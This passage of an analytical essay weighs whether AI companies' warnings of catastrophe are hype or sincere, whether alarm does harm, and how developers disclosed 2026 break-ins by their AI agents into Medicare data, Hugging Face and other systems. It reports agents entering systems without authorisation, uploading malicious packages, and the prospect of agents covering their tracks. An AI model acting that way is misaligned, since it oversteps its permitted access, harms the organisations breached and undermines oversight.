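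Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI also gave up sales by withholding its newest model over safety concerns. A sceptic can reply that an unreleased model makes a good advertisement, since nobody outside the company can check how powerful it is. But that advertisement would be expensive, and customers who can't buy the model may go to a competitor.

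Coxon does not fit the hype theory well. He named both companies he had worked for and said that neither was acting responsibly, whereas Mint's essay holds that the people shaping the story avoid blaming any particular company. NDTV reported in September 2026 that he had left before his equity vested, meaning before the shares he was earning became his to keep.

If Anthropic's warnings were advertising for its share sale in November, they might have stopped afterwards. About a week after the listing, Amodei was still saying that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. But a week is a short time, and executives may have more shares to sell. The share price had fallen below its first-day level by then, possibly for reasons unrelated to the warnings.

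Even the statement in Anthropic's regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is ambiguous. Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose important risks, and investors can sue if a company leaves one out. Lawyers therefore tend to list everything, so the sentence may reflect caution about lawsuits more than candour or salesmanship.

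Self-interest may better explain how companies present the danger than why their employees believe in it. Marks wrote that AI developers carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible competitors. A person can sincerely hold that belief and also profit from it.

### Whether loud warnings do harm

AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* objects that hardly anyone considers another possibility, that the warnings are sincere but wrong and hinder efforts to make AI safer. A milder view is that nobody knows enough to warn so forcefully.

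Three experts took roughly this milder view on 21 September at a New York event of the International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the United Nations. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, was asked about Coxon. She said scientists should work out what they do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, objected that people talk about AI either as if killer robots were coming or as if the danger hardly mattered. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, warned that "someone else can also shout very loudly".

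Barral works for a company that sells AI, so her employer benefits if the public stays calm. Bengio, by contrast, wanted a worldwide discussion of how uncertain and how severe the risks are, in which people separate what scientists have observed from what they can plausibly infer. Such a discussion might still lead to very alarming conclusions.

*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, supports the same side. It cites three large reviews to show that experts do not agree that extinction is likely, and says follow-up analyses traced the recent break-ins by AI agents mainly to poor oversight and engineering flaws. These points count against confident predictions of doom, but they don't show that the danger is small. Disagreement among experts also means that nobody has ruled out extinction, and poor oversight is a concern in itself as the systems become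 more capable.

Commentators disagreed about how strong a warning should be. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, and Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, reached nearly opposite conclusions within a week of each other. Sharp accepted that anxiety about AI is rational but called the public conversation of the previous ten days absurd and irresponsible.

Quiet warnings can fail too. AI as Normal Technology, though sceptical about extinction, gives an example. In 2019 a report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. The experts in New York would like warnings about AI to be this sober and numerical. Governments had received similar advice from a series of panels since 2009 and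 never carried out most of it.

Nobody has yet shown that alarming language about AI does the damage its critics expect. Experiments have found that reading about the risk of extinction from AI does not distract people from its present harms. American opinion on AI has divided along party lines, which is the kind of polarized debate Bengio feared, but the warnings may not have caused the division.

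### When companies disclosed break-ins by their agents

Specific incidents are better evidence of withholding information than tone is, because incidents have dates. An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task on a computer by itself. In 2026, agents that several companies were training or testing got into other organisations' computers.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives most of the dates for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The dates for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and those for Anthropic come from an Anadolu Agency report in July. A dash means the agency gave no reason for a delay.

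| Where the agents got in | When | When the developer knew | When others learned | Reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public Medicare statistics (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | Australian government 10 September, public in late September | OpenAI wanted more facts first |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part later that month | OpenAI had not noticed |
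| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | – |

Outsiders exposed some other cases. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a break-in at a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Researchers also revealed that the company's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a store of shared code. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been there but called their actions "benign". Meta disclosed one break-in, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth.

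The Medicare case is the clearest example of delay. Twelve weeks passed between the access and OpenAI's message to the government. For much of that time OpenAI did not know about the breach, so it was not withholding anything. It discovered the breach in August while reviewing its training records after the Hugging Face attack. But it then waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on the exact date of discovery, before emailing the government at a publicly available address. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

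OpenAI said it had wanted to establish more facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Thai meteorologists who issued no tsunami warning in 2004 also said they had lacked certainty, but unlike OpenAI, they mentioned panic too. OpenAI had other reasons to hesitate, since an admission could bring lawsuits, new rules and lost customers in a country where it wanted business.

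Fear of public panic would be a poor explanation anyway, because OpenAI could have privately told the Australian government agency that runs the Medicare website. That would have alarmed only a few officials, unless they published the news at once.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports, from emails and texts released on 23 November, that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Staff then worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public a few days later. This looks like slow administration followed by concern about appearances. The delay probably did little harm, because OpenAI said its agents had not reached personal health records.

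OpenAI could not have warned anyone during the attack on Hugging Face because, according to Singal, it noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. But its first account made the incident seem much smaller than it was. The public learned only in late August that about 1,200 agents had been involved, from a new statement by OpenAI and a detailed report by independent researchers whom OpenAI had brought in. OpenAI is unlikely to have invited them if it was determined to keep the incident secret.

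No company or official gave fear of panic as a reason for these delays. Ignorance, unfinished investigations and embarrassment explain the known facts better. The facts also count against the hype theory, since a company eager to advertise its agents' powers would not describe their break-ins as benign or wait for a news agency to find them. Still, these are only the incidents that came to light. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that future agents might cover their tracks better and that companies could "paper over" such problems.

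Governments have a different motive for playing down the danger. On the day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". An official who believes that has reason to discourage anything that might slow American companies, even if he doesn't expect the public to panic. But Bessent said this openly, so voters can judge the policy.

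### What companies have to disclose

Few laws would have forced OpenAI to tell Australians sooner. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's email would have been on time only if the company had discovered the breach on or after 26 August.

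California's reporting requirement probably did not apply, because it mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, as well as models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads unpublished health statistics may do none of these. Any report would also have gone to California's government rather than Australia's, and California keeps such reports out of its public records. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, which may matter more for the kind of information Coxon described.

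Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator. However, "serious" again means harm such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support it. By then, according to Information Age, the company had told more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. The Bloomberg editorial says Congress should require confidential disclosure of incidents and dangerous capabilities. It also welcomes the precautions that AI executives had recently agreed to at the White House, including outside audits, but these are voluntary. Anthropic has promised independent evaluators permanent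 access to its models, much like the access employees have. Amodei compared this to having a food inspector.

Fear of causing panic is no reason to withhold a confidential report, because a company that tells only a regulator cannot frighten the public. Confidential reporting also lets the regulator decide whether to publish, instead of the company that would benefit from silence. But a regulator may withhold information for its own reasons, as Japan's did in 2011 when it forbade TEPCO to announce the rising pressure in a reactor. A fixed publication date would limit this, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

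### Whether admitting danger makes people anxious

Two days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Gardels (2026), the editor of the magazine Noema, published an essay titled *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. He welcomed a pause and doubted whether anyone could develop safeguards strong enough to keep AI under human control, and he did not argue for silence about the danger.

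The claim in his title is plausible. A warning from the head of an AI company is harder to dismiss than one from a critic because it seems to go against the speaker's interests. Retelling can also make an admission sound worse. Gardels wrote that Amodei had acknowledged that humans are losing control of the latest models, but the passage he quotes says only that progress "could outrun our ability" to control them. The September polls and the experiments on AI warnings can't settle whether the claim in the title is right, because they mostly measured opinions rather than anxiety.

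Even if Gardels is right, raised anxiety does harm only in some cases. A woman who worries after hearing about a gas leak and opens the windows is better off for having worried. If she can do nothing, worrying only makes her feel worse, which was Sommer's objection to announcing an unstoppable asteroid. Warnings about AI fall in between, because one person can do almost nothing about the danger but a worried electorate can demand safety laws.

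Alarm can do real harm. In Il Foglio's *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026), a columnist describes how a summer of reading about climate change brought despair, a numbing of the will and guilt towards the children. Then the warnings about AI began. The columnist doubts that alarm does much for either cause and thinks it fuels panic that not everyone can handle. The article also links such alarm to suicidal impulses among thirteen-year-olds but gives no data, and the columnist's own distress is only one case.

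That distress was not panic in the strict sense. The columnist tried not to think about AI and opened Instagram for comfort. Witte's model of frightening messages predicts this kind of avoidance in people who feel threatened and helpless. Officials who want to prevent such distress would do better to tell people what could reduce the danger than to hide the danger from them.

Amodei tried something like this. When asked on CBS what the steepening progress of AI meant, he said, "It doesn't mean we need to panic today", and called the progress a sign that companies should slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his essay as saying that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown gives the public a remedy to support, but people may doubt that it will work, since he admitted in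 the CBS interview that he didn't know whether a worldwide speed limit was possible.

### Limits of the comparison with disasters

Research on floods and hurricanes applies to some warnings about AI much better than to others. The most obvious difference between natural hazards and AI is in estimating the probability of a disaster. Volcanologists have records of past eruptions, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, while the Bloomberg editorial cites analyses that find it all but implausible. The rule for issuing a warning (p × L > H) is of little use when people disagree this widely about p.

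Amodei declined to give CNN a figure because it would make the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what companies and governments do. His point is sound. Unlike an asteroid's path, the danger from AI might also depend on how people react to the news. With about 8 billion people alive, a warning that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, which would justify a good deal of worry. But a warning that strengthened opposition to safety laws could raise the chance instead, and nobody can measure a change that small in either direction.

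AI companies that warn about AI are also building it. Volcanologists and weather forecasters can't prevent the hazards they warn about, but an AI company could at least stop its own work, so listeners wonder whether it means what it says. Marks's answer, that competitors would carry on regardless, may be true, but it makes the warning harder to believe.

The warnings do not give an exact date either. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, the decade will probably pass without one, and many people will remember a false alarm even though the estimate was right. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people find exponential growth hard to grasp. For example, a river that doubles in depth every day may look harmless two days before it floods the town.

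Ordinary people can't inspect an unreleased model the way residents warned of a flood can look at the river, so they have to judge the danger by how the experts behave. The students in the smoke-filled room judged it by one another's behavior. If Coxon is right that his colleagues were frightened in private and sounded sensible in public, outsiders would have seen calm experts going to work each day and wrongly concluded that they weren't worried. Hubinger and Marks gave outsiders better information by saying what they believed.

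No advice about AI catastrophe is comparable to "move to higher ground", because no family can protect itself by acting alone.

The comparison works much better for a particular break-in. If a hospital learns that an AI agent entered its network on a certain date, it can check its records, change its passwords and tell patients if their data leaked. It needs to know early, even if the developer is still investigating.
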